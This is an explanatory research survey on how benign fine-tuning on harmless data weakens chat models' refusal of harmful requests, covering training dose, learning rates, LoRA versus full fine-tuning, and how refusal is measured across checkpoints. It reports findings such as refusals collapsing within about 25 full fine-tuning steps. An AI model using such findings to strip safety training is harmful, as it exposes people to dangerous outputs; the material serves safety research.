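# How Training Steps, Epochs and Learning Rate Affect Refusal Loss in Benign Fine-Tuning

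## Refusal, harmless training data and the amount of training

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer requests in conversation. Part of that training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. Companies and researchers often train such a model further on their own data, for example to make it better at mathematics or customer support. This is called fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal, but it can still make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. How much refusal the model loses depends partly on how long the training runs and how large its updates are.

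### How a model learns to refuse, and how harmless data can undo it

The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is by example. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer pairs each prompt with the answer the model ought to give, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. If some of the prompts are harmful and their paired answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse. Few such examples are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the data and the trained model answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely. But training only on refusals can make a model refuse harmless prompts too, so developers mix in helpful answers. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three of five models trained only on refusals were declining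 more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten updates.

Many developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The scores can come from a reward model trained on ranked pairs of answers. For the open model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the pairs rank a safe answer above an unsafe one when the prompt is harmful, and a helpful answer above a needless refusal when the prompt is harmless. This training works well but not perfectly. The large model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

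Supervised fine-tuning works by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt *x* and a target answer *y* made of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

where θ stands for the weights and p is the probability the model gives to each token of the target answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss; one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The sum usually covers only the answer and skips the prompt.

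In benign fine-tuning, every *x* is a harmless prompt and every *y* is a helpful answer, so no term in the loss depends on how the model responds to harmful prompts. But the same weights produce the responses to both kinds of prompt. An update that makes the right solution to an algebra problem more probable also changes how the model responds to a request for malware, and if that change is toward compliance, no term in the loss counteracts it.

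*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023; ICLR 2024) gave the first broad demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. After one epoch on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the share of harmful requests whose responses received the worst harmfulness score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

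Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, though harmful data reduced safety more. According to *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small amount of fine-tuning can undo most of the safety training in some small models, including Gemma-3-1B-IT.

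Not all harmless data do this, however. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 Alpaca examples and found that it then failed to refuse 18.46% of harmful test requests. With 50,000 examples from another instruction set, ORCA, the figure was 0.19%. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the training questions the same but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own, and harmful compliance was much lower. They conclude that new content or format causes the damage more than the mechanics of fine-tuning do. The amount of training therefore can't fully explain refusal loss, and any effect it has will depend on the dataset.

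### Steps, epochs and learning rate

At each optimizer step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out the gradient (how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly) and updates the weights once. The batch size is the number of examples used for one update. If a batch is too big for the computer's memory, the program can process it in pieces and add up their gradients before updating the weights, which is called gradient accumulation. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) uses 32 pieces of 4 examples for a batch size of 128, so calculating the number of steps from a batch size of 4 would give 32 times too many.

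An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The learning rate, η, scales the size of each update. Typical values are tiny, such as 0.00002 (written 2e-5 in code). A learning-rate schedule changes η during the run. Usually the rate rises from zero over the first few percent of steps (the warm-up), then decays toward zero along a straight line or a cosine curve. Some runs hold it constant.

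Two formulas tie these together:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}} \qquad\qquad \text{cumulative learning rate} = \sum_{k=1}^{\text{steps}} \eta_k$$

Training on 8,000 examples for 3 epochs with a batch size of 64 takes 24,000 ÷ 64 = 375 steps. At a constant learning rate of 2e-5, the cumulative learning rate is 375 × 0.00002 = 0.0075. If the rate instead decays linearly from 2e-5 to zero, its average is half the peak, so the cumulative rate is about 0.00375.

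It also matters which weights the updates can change. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tested a range of learning rates for both methods on nine models. The rate that gave the lowest loss on held-out task data was near 1e-3 for LoRA, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't measure how well the models kept their refusals, but it does mean that 2e-5 is an ordinary rate for full fine-tuning and a very low one for LoRA.

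The arithmetic makes published experiments easier to compare. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), another study of benign fine-tuning, reports a main training run of 300 steps at batch size 4. The table compares that run with two others and the example above. The sums in the last column assume a constant learning rate and would be lower with decay. The Alpaca row uses Kim and colleagues' count of 49,800 examples.

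| Run | Method | Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Learning rate | Sum at constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | either | 8,000 | 64 | 3 | 375 | 2e-5 | 0.0075 |
| Qi and colleagues, Alpaca | full | 49,800 | 128 | 1 | about 390 | 2e-5 | 0.0078 |
| Fraser and colleagues | LoRA | 14,624 | 64 | 5 | about 1,140 | 2e-5 | 0.023 |
| *Safety Offset Learning* | LoRA | 1,000 | 4 | 1.2 | 300 | 1e-4 | 0.03 |

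The run with the fewest examples has the highest cumulative learning rate. Its total is almost four times that of the Alpaca run, although it processes only 1,200 examples in all and the Alpaca run processes nearly 50,000.

### Refusal rate, attack success rate and refusal margin

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Declining a harmless request is a false refusal, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) measures on a separate set of borderline prompts.

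Most papers report the attack success rate, or ASR, instead: the share of harmful test requests whose answers a scorer marks as unsafe or as not refused. Higher is worse. The name comes from research on deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, and it has stuck even where nobody is attacking anything. With K test requests h₁ to h_K, Kim and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} S\big(f_\theta(h_i)\big)$$

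where f is the model's answer and S is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. Everything hangs on S. One common choice searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and scores 1 if it finds none, which makes ASR simply 100% minus the refusal rate. Another asks a second model to judge how harmful the answer is, and then the two no longer add up to 100%, because an answer can be neither a refusal nor any use to a criminal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report both kinds of score for this reason.

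Refusal rate and ASR both rest on a yes-or-no verdict for each request. The refusal margin is continuous: it measures how much more strongly the model favors beginning a refusal than beginning a compliant answer. *Steering to Say No* (2026) computes a version of it from the probabilities of the very first output token, where R is a set of tokens that typically open a refusal:

$$\text{margin}(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} p_t \; - \; \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

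Suppose a model has one way to open a refusal and one way to comply. The margin between their log-probabilities is 4.6 if the refusal has 99% of the probability and 0.4 if it has 60%. A model that always picks the more likely opening refuses in both cases, so its refusal rate stays the same even though most of the margin is gone. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this margin that compares the log-likelihood of a whole refusal with that of a whole helpful answer.

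Margins also have a weakness, because models refuse in more than one way. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the probability that it would open with "I can't". That opening accounted for about 88% of the model's refusals, and the score separated refusals from other answers only moderately well (0.764 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Dose and response

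Benign fine-tuning can be studied the way toxicologists study a dose-response relation, by varying the dose, holding everything else fixed and recording how the effect changes. Here the dose is the amount and strength of training, and the response is the change in refusal rate, ASR or refusal margin. As the dose increases, refusal could fall steadily, stay flat up to some threshold and then drop, or fall and then rise again at high doses.

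Increasing the amount of training in one way also changes it in others. Going from one epoch to three triples the steps, stretches the decay schedule and shows the model every example three times. The term "one epoch" is also ambiguous. A researcher can save a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each epoch of one long run, as Fraser and colleagues did, or train separately for each number of epochs with a schedule that fits each length, as O'Neill and colleagues did. In the worked example with linear decay, the checkpoint after the first of three epochs has had 125 steps at learning rates that fall from 2e-5 to about 1.3e-5 and add up to 0.0021. A separate one-epoch run also has 125 steps, but its rate falls to zero and the sum is 0.00125. The checkpoint's sum is two-thirds larger, and the checkpoint is saved while the updates are still big.

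Some evidence suggests that the learning-rate schedule matters. O'Neill and colleagues trained the same model twice for eight epochs, once with learning-rate decay and once at a constant rate. Loss on held-out data was nearly the same (0.14 and 0.13), but the score on a general instruction-following test was 0.39 with decay and 0.15 without. This is a single comparison, and it measured instruction-following, not refusal. The constant run presumably also had about twice the cumulative learning rate, so the comparison can't show whether decay helped in itself or only by lowering that total.

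Repeating training examples has an effect separate from the number of steps. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of steps at 51,200 and varied how many times the model saw each example. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% accuracy on hard reasoning tests after one pass over 51,200 long worked solutions, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 of them. Repetition may well affect refusal too, though this is an inference from its large effect on reasoning.

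Halving the batch size at a fixed number of epochs doubles the number of steps and the cumulative learning rate, and also makes each gradient noisier. These combined effects may help explain why published results on extra epochs disagree, and why Qi and colleagues, who found more damage with larger learning rates and smaller batches, could not say which part of the change was responsible.

### Why the summed learning rate is only a rough dose

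Under plain gradient descent, each update equals the learning rate times the gradient. Most of the experiments above use AdamW, an adaptive optimizer, which rescales the update for every weight separately. Leaving out a small term that shrinks the weights, its rule is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k} + \epsilon}$$

where m̂ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v̂ a running average of their squares, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient keeps pointing the same way, the fraction is close to 1 and the weight moves by about η per step, however small the gradient. If the gradient flips sign from batch to batch, the average in the numerator nearly cancels and the weight goes almost nowhere. A cumulative learning rate of 0.0075 is therefore nearer to a ceiling on how far a weight can travel than to a measurement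 of how far it went.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) makes this more exact for the case where noise dominates the gradients. In its approximation, *k* steps at learning rate η correspond to a training time of kη for plain gradient descent, but kη² for Adam, the method AdamW is based on. In the paper's simplest case, the steady drift of the weights grows with kη, while the variance of their random movement grows with kη². Halving the learning rate and doubling the steps therefore leaves the sum of the learning rates and the drift unchanged but halves the variance, so two runs with equal sums can end with different weights.

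Experiments on forgetting in general suggest that the sum of the learning rate over all steps is a fair measure of the amount of training at low rates, but not at high ones. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, the rate times the number of steps needed was constant. At high rates, the models forgot more English by the time they reached the same Spanish loss. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) also finds deeper forgetting at higher rates, although in its idealized theory the learning rate only changes how fast training proceeds.

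Even at the same learning rate, early training steps can cause more forgetting than late ones, because the loss is higher. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on the forgetting that one step can cause. This limit grows with the learning rate times the square root of the current loss.

The starting checkpoint also affects how much a model forgets. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that the same number of steps at the same learning rate caused more forgetting in checkpoints whose loss rises more steeply when their weights change. None of these four papers is about refusal. If refusal behaves like other things a model can forget, the cumulative learning rate is most useful for comparing runs of the same model, trained by the same method, at low, similar learning rates.

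## Measuring refusal at each checkpoint

To draw a refusal curve, a researcher saves checkpoints during training, sends the same harmful prompts to each one and plots the share of answers that count as failures. Each point depends on the prompts, the decoding setting (how the model turns its probabilities into text) and the scorer (the rule or model that labels each answer). If any of these changes between checkpoints, the curve can move even if the model's tendency to refuse stays the same.

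### Prompts and decoding

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten on each of 44 topics. The 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested complied with roughly a tenth of harassment requests on average, but most readily gave legal advice, so a model's ASR depends heavily on the mix of topics. It also depends on wording and formatting. Rewriting the requests in technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight models they tried. Leaving out the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's raised compliance by 7 to 30 points in Llama-2 and Gemma models.

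The main decoding setting is temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Larsen (*The Instability of Safety*, 2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts, five times at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got different labels across the five tries. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5% to 12%, probably because of hardware rounding differences and inconsistency in the judge.

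Measuring refusal at temperature 0 can make a gradual decline look sudden, because the model keeps refusing until compliance becomes the more likely answer. At temperature 1, a model with a 60% chance of refusing fails to refuse on about four tries in ten, so the decline shows up earlier.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise and recommends averaging several answers to each prompt instead. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, averaging four answers per prompt halves the variance of the score. Averaging more answers can reduce the variance by at most two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. The refusal margin avoids the randomness of sampled answers entirely.

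### Three kinds of scorer

Phrase matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse. It takes almost no compute, but it mislabels answers that decline in words missing from its list and answers that include a refusal phrase but then help anyway. The phrase detector in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) labeled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe answers.

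A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given written scoring instructions. It typically counts an answer as a failure if the answer gives real help, even with a disclaimer. Judges' labels sometimes depend more on an answer's topic than on its content. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, human annotators checked 500 of a judge's labels and found 43 safe answers marked unsafe, but only 3 unsafe answers marked safe. Judges are also less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on violence, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). A judge can also refuse to give a verdict. When Xie and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B to reason before judging, it agreed with humans less often than chance because the unsafe requests led it to decline the task.

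A trained safety classifier is a model fine-tuned on labeled examples, and what it counts as failure depends on those labels. Meta's Llama Guard flags content that falls under a list of hazards. SORRY-Bench's classifier, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, flags any answer that substantially helps with the request. Classifiers can fail on text unlike their training data. For example, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that Llama Guard 3 marked many incoherent one-character answers as unsafe.

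Xie and colleagues compared all three kinds of scorer with human labels on 4,400 answers. The table gives their results. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Scorer | Kappa | Refusals recognized | Complying answers caught | Measured rise if true ASR rises 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.37 | 74.5% | 65.9% | 8 points |
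| GPT-4o as judge | 0.79 | 96.5% | 79.6% | 15 points |
| Llama Guard 2 | about 0.4 | 85.7% | 53.7% | 8 points |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.61 | 73.8% | 97.7% | 14 points |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.81 | 91.1% | 93.4% | 17 points |

If a scorer recognizes a share *r* of refusals and catches a share *c* of complying answers, then

$$\text{measured ASR} = c \times \text{true ASR} + (1 - r)(1 - \text{true ASR})$$

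so any change in the true ASR appears multiplied by *c* + *r* − 1. For phrase matching that factor is 0.40, which would flatten a real rise of 20 points to 8. It would also put a model with a true ASR of 10% at about 30%.

These factors will not carry over exactly to other tests. Half of the labeled answers were responses to altered prompts, such as translated or encoded ones, and the Mistral classifier had been trained on human labels for the same instructions. The calculation also assumes that a scorer's error rates stay the same throughout training, but fine-tuning can change how a model phrases its refusals, which will change a phrase matcher's error rates.

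### Sampling error

Even a perfect scorer sees only a sample of the harmful requests a model could receive. If the true ASR is *p* and the test has *n* independent prompts with one answer each, the standard error of the measured ASR is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{300}} \approx 0.017$$

for a true ASR of 10% and 300 prompts. That is 1.7 points, and the 95% range is 1.96 times as wide on each side, or ±3.4 points. A checkpoint with a true ASR of 10% will therefore usually score somewhere between 6.6% and 13.4%. Halving the range takes four times as many prompts.

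Very small tests are nearly useless for measuring refusal at each checkpoint. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a study of defenses against harmful fine-tuning, trained the same configuration twice and got refusal rates 20 points apart, a difference of two answers on its ten-prompt test. At a measured refusal rate of 50%, ten prompts give a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%.

The formula often understates the standard error for larger tests as well, because prompts are rarely independent. Five paraphrases of one request provide less information than five different requests. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that held here, the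 true standard error would be between 2.9 and 4.3 points.

### Comparing neighboring checkpoints

Suppose one checkpoint gives 30 unsafe answers out of 300 (10%) and the next gives 42 (14%). If each had answered a separate random set of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.6 points. The 95% range for the rise would be 4 ± 5.2 points, which includes zero.

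With the same prompts for both checkpoints, a researcher can compare them prompt by prompt. Only the prompts on which the two differ carry information. If *b* prompts went from refused to unsafe and *c* went the other way, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 16 prompts became unsafe and 4 became safe, the rise is still 4 points, but the standard error falls to 1.5 and the 95% range becomes 4 ± 2.9 points, which excludes zero. If 38 had become unsafe and 26 safe, the standard error would be 2.7, no smaller than without pairing. Neighboring checkpoints of one run have nearly the same weights, so their results should usually be closer to the first case.

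Pairing works less well when answers are noisy, since some prompts change label even if the model doesn't change. Averaging can help. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were evaluated on the same 500 coding tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the runs differed. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. For a refusal curve, the same method would give stronger evidence that refusal changed, but less detail about when.

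If the prompts used at every checkpoint happen to include unusually easy requests to refuse, every checkpoint will look safer than it is, even if the curve is smooth. Wang points out that training curves in general show the noise in the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions.

### Variation between training runs

A paired comparison can show that two particular checkpoints differ, but not that another epoch will usually have the same effect. A second run on the same data might go differently, because random seeds control details such as the order of the training examples, and changing only the seed produces a different model.

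Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and an equal-sized subset of Alpaca, using five seeds for each model and dataset. After each of five epochs, they tested the model on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts at temperatures 0 and 0.7 and scored the answers with the benchmark's Mistral classifier. They had 150 checkpoints in total, including those from runs that trained the model on its own answers.

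For all four pairings of model and dataset, compliance with harmful requests rose substantially after fine-tuning, then rose further or stayed at the higher level in later epochs. The size of the rise depended on the seed. The gap between runs was widest for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, which complied with 73% of the requests in one run and 82% in another. The models from all five runs answered the same prompts, so this gap comes from the training runs and from the randomness of sampled answers. A range of 9 points among five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a difference of less than about 11 points between two single runs could be due to chance.

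Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, and the spread was generally larger after fine-tuning than before. One Llama checkpoint rebuked the user for requesting racist insults on one try and wrote them on another. The Llama models complied more often on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single run might have shown the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear effect of temperature.

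Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the pretrained versions, which have not had a chat model's refusal training. If they used those versions, their results are better evidence about measurement noise than about how much refusal a chat model loses. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, and it became safer on average. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after fine-tuning. If so, a curve from a hosted model doesn't isolate the effect of training.

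Variation between seeds isn't always this large. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B, at every epoch up to the twelfth. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts differed between seeds by at most 2.3 points, though the false refusal rate differed by up to 8 points.

When several runs are impractical, the last few checkpoints of a single run may give a rough idea of the noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the spread of scores across these checkpoints closely tracked the spread across runs with different data orders. That result comes from general benchmarks, such as science questions, so applying it to refusal is an inference.

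### Choosing a checkpoint without fooling oneself

*Safety for Whom?* recommends choosing a stopping point from the measured curves instead of assuming that the last epoch is best. This is sensible, but it introduces a bias, because the checkpoint with the lowest measured ASR is likely to be one that measurement error made look safer than it is.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the size of this effect for normally distributed errors. The best of 4 equally good candidates looks better than it is by 1.03 standard errors on average, and the best of 16 by 1.77. If 16 checkpoints all had a true ASR of 10% and independent errors with a standard error of 1.7 points, the lowest score would average about 6.9%, and a researcher might report that stopping at that step had lowered ASR by 3 points. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this bias,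 because part of the error is then common to all of them and doesn't affect which one scores lowest.

Experiments in other settings show that the bias can be large. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite only if it scored better on a test. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) split the tasks of 14 public benchmarks in half, ranked models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average.

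The remedy is to measure refusal on a second set of harmful prompts that was not used to choose the checkpoint. *PragReST* (2026), a paper on training models to understand implied meaning, takes this approach with a different skill. It uses one fixed set of questions to select among checkpoints from every training step, and reports results on benchmarks that share no items with that set. For refusal, the second set should contain new requests, not paraphrases of the old ones, and the original model should answer it too, so that both models are compared on the same prompts.

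The second set also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the bias on average but left single estimates off by about 6 points, which is larger than many of the differences between neighboring checkpoints. If the chosen checkpoint does badly on the second set and the researcher picks another, that set has become part of the selection, and the researcher needs a third set to get an unbiased estimate.

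## How refusal changes in the first steps of training

Benign fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals in 25 optimizer steps or leave them almost unchanged after 1,000. The fastest drops in refusal occurred with full fine-tuning and the slow ones with LoRA, but the experiments also differed in learning rate, data and test prompts.

### Loss within 25 steps

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the released model, one with extra refusal training on 256 examples, and one with extra refusal training on about 10,000. They fine-tuned each version for five epochs on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly. To measure attack success rate (ASR), they had GPT-4o mini judge the answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, and averaged the results over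 two seeds.

Full fine-tuning used a batch size of 20, so the separate runs for the four data sizes took 25, 125, 250 and 1,250 steps. The shortest run trained the model on 100 examples five times each, whereas the first 25 steps of the longest run would cover 500 different examples once. The table gives ASR in percent for the smallest and largest Alpaca runs.

| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
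|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

In the released Llama model, 25 steps of full fine-tuning raised ASR from 6.2% to 75.4%. After 1,250 steps, it was 71.2%. The drop may well be noise, since Guo and colleagues' two sets of results for 100 random Alpaca examples differ by up to 3.8 points. They report that with 500 and 1,000 examples, too, ASR jumps at once and stays high under full fine-tuning but climbs gradually under LoRA. Fine-tuning on 100 Dolly examples gave similar results, raising ASR to 66.9% in the released Llama model and 73.6% in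 the released Qwen model.

Extra refusal training didn't prevent the loss. The 10,000-refusal version had been trained for about 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5. Assuming constant learning rates, the sum of the learning rate over those steps was 40 times the sum over the 25 Alpaca steps that followed. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, those 25 steps cut the share of requests handled safely from 90.5% to 47.0%, almost back to the released model's 44.8%. The method of refusal training also made little difference. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its ASR rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and was 67.9% after 5,000.

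To test whether a few examples cause most of the refusal loss, Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful training data, then trained only on the 100 that matched least. ASR in the released Llama model reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%, but in the 10,000-refusal version it led to a higher ASR than random selection (70.6% against 63.4%). The choice of examples affects how much refusal the model loses, but none of these selections kept ASR below 50%.

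Guo and colleagues did not measure refusal between the start of training and step 25, so it could have collapsed on the third step or the twentieth. Their results therefore can't test the fourth-power law in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which predicts that the damage starts slowly and then speeds up.

### Slower loss with LoRA

LoRA changed the released Llama model much more slowly. After 100 examples its ASR was 2.4%, lower than before training, and after 5,000 it was 44.8%. Qwen lost even less of its refusal behavior, with an ASR of 9.1% after 5,000 examples. These LoRA runs used a batch size of 32, so training took about 20 steps with 100 examples and 785 with 5,000.

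*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports an improvement, like the small one at 100 examples. Ordinary LoRA training on benign data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 95%. So benign fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusal, at least not at first.

Part of LoRA's apparent protection may come from its relatively low learning rate rather than from LoRA itself. Guo and colleagues used a rate of 5e-5 for full fine-tuning and 2e-4 for LoRA. The LoRA rate is four times higher, but O'Neill and colleagues found the best rates near 3e-5 for full fine-tuning and 1e-3 for LoRA. By that standard, Guo and colleagues ran full fine-tuning at about 1.7 times its best rate and LoRA at a fifth of its best rate. This explanation is an inference, since Guo and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equally well-tuned rates.

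*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how the choice of learning rate can affect a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, although its task was to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At the original learning rates, the test of whether the two methods performed equally well was inconclusive. Tuning the learning rate for each method raised LoRA's score by 1.9 points and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.6, and the two were then equivalent.

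LoRA can also damage refusal quickly when the learning rate is high. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one epoch of LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly at 5e-4 made answers to HEx-PHI prompts substantially more harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean harmfulness score after training was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

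A third method in Guo and colleagues' experiments, adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning. ASAM shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favors solutions where small weight changes raise the loss only a little. The ASAM runs used a batch size of 10, so 100 examples took 50 steps instead of 25. ASR still rose less than with full fine-tuning, to 63.3% instead of 75.4% in the released Llama model and to 32.7% instead of 63.6% in Qwen. After 5,000 examples, the advantage had nearly disappeared in Llama (68.5% against 71.2%) and was gone in Qwen (60.3% against 57.9%).

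### Runs that barely changed in 1,000 steps

*Safety Offset Learning* reports checkpoint curves for control runs that cover a longer stretch of LoRA training. These runs used 1,000 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, with a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 1e-4. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed close to its starting level of safety throughout the longest run, which lasted 1,000 steps, or four epochs. At the last step, its ASR was 4% on AdvBench, a set of 520 bluntly worded harmful requests. The ASR was 2% when the model was trained instead on 1,000 dialogue summaries from SAMSum, and 3% with 1,000 GSM8K problems.

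These ASRs come from phrase matching, but scores from a language-model judge support them. On a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), the Alpaca-trained model's AdvBench answers averaged 1.04 at step 1,000. The score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose refusal collapsed in Guo and colleagues' experiment, rose from 1.01 to only 1.13 after 300 of these gentler steps.

If learning rates were constant, the 1,000-step run had a cumulative learning rate of 0.1, which is 80 times the 0.00125 of the 25-step run that raised ASR to 75.4%. But the LoRA run used only a tenth of the rate that O'Neill and colleagues found best. The adapters that *Safety Offset Learning* describes in detail are also small. They have rank 8, compared with 32 for Guo and colleagues, and are attached to two of the attention matrices in each layer. Any of these differences could have slowed the loss of refusal,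 and no experiment has separated their effects.

The choice of test prompts probably matters too. At step 300, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.04 on AdvBench but 1.68 on HarmBench and 1.50 on SORRY-Bench, whose requests are more varied. Some of that gap may have existed before training, but the scores show that AdvBench is the easiest of the three to pass.

Other studies, including *RefusalGuard*, found more damage from the same kinds of data. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the attack success rate on HEx-PHI for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and to 30.9% after fine-tuning on SAMSum. The flat curves therefore describe a particular combination of model, settings and test, and don't establish that these datasets are safe to train on.

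### Fragile refusals or excessive training

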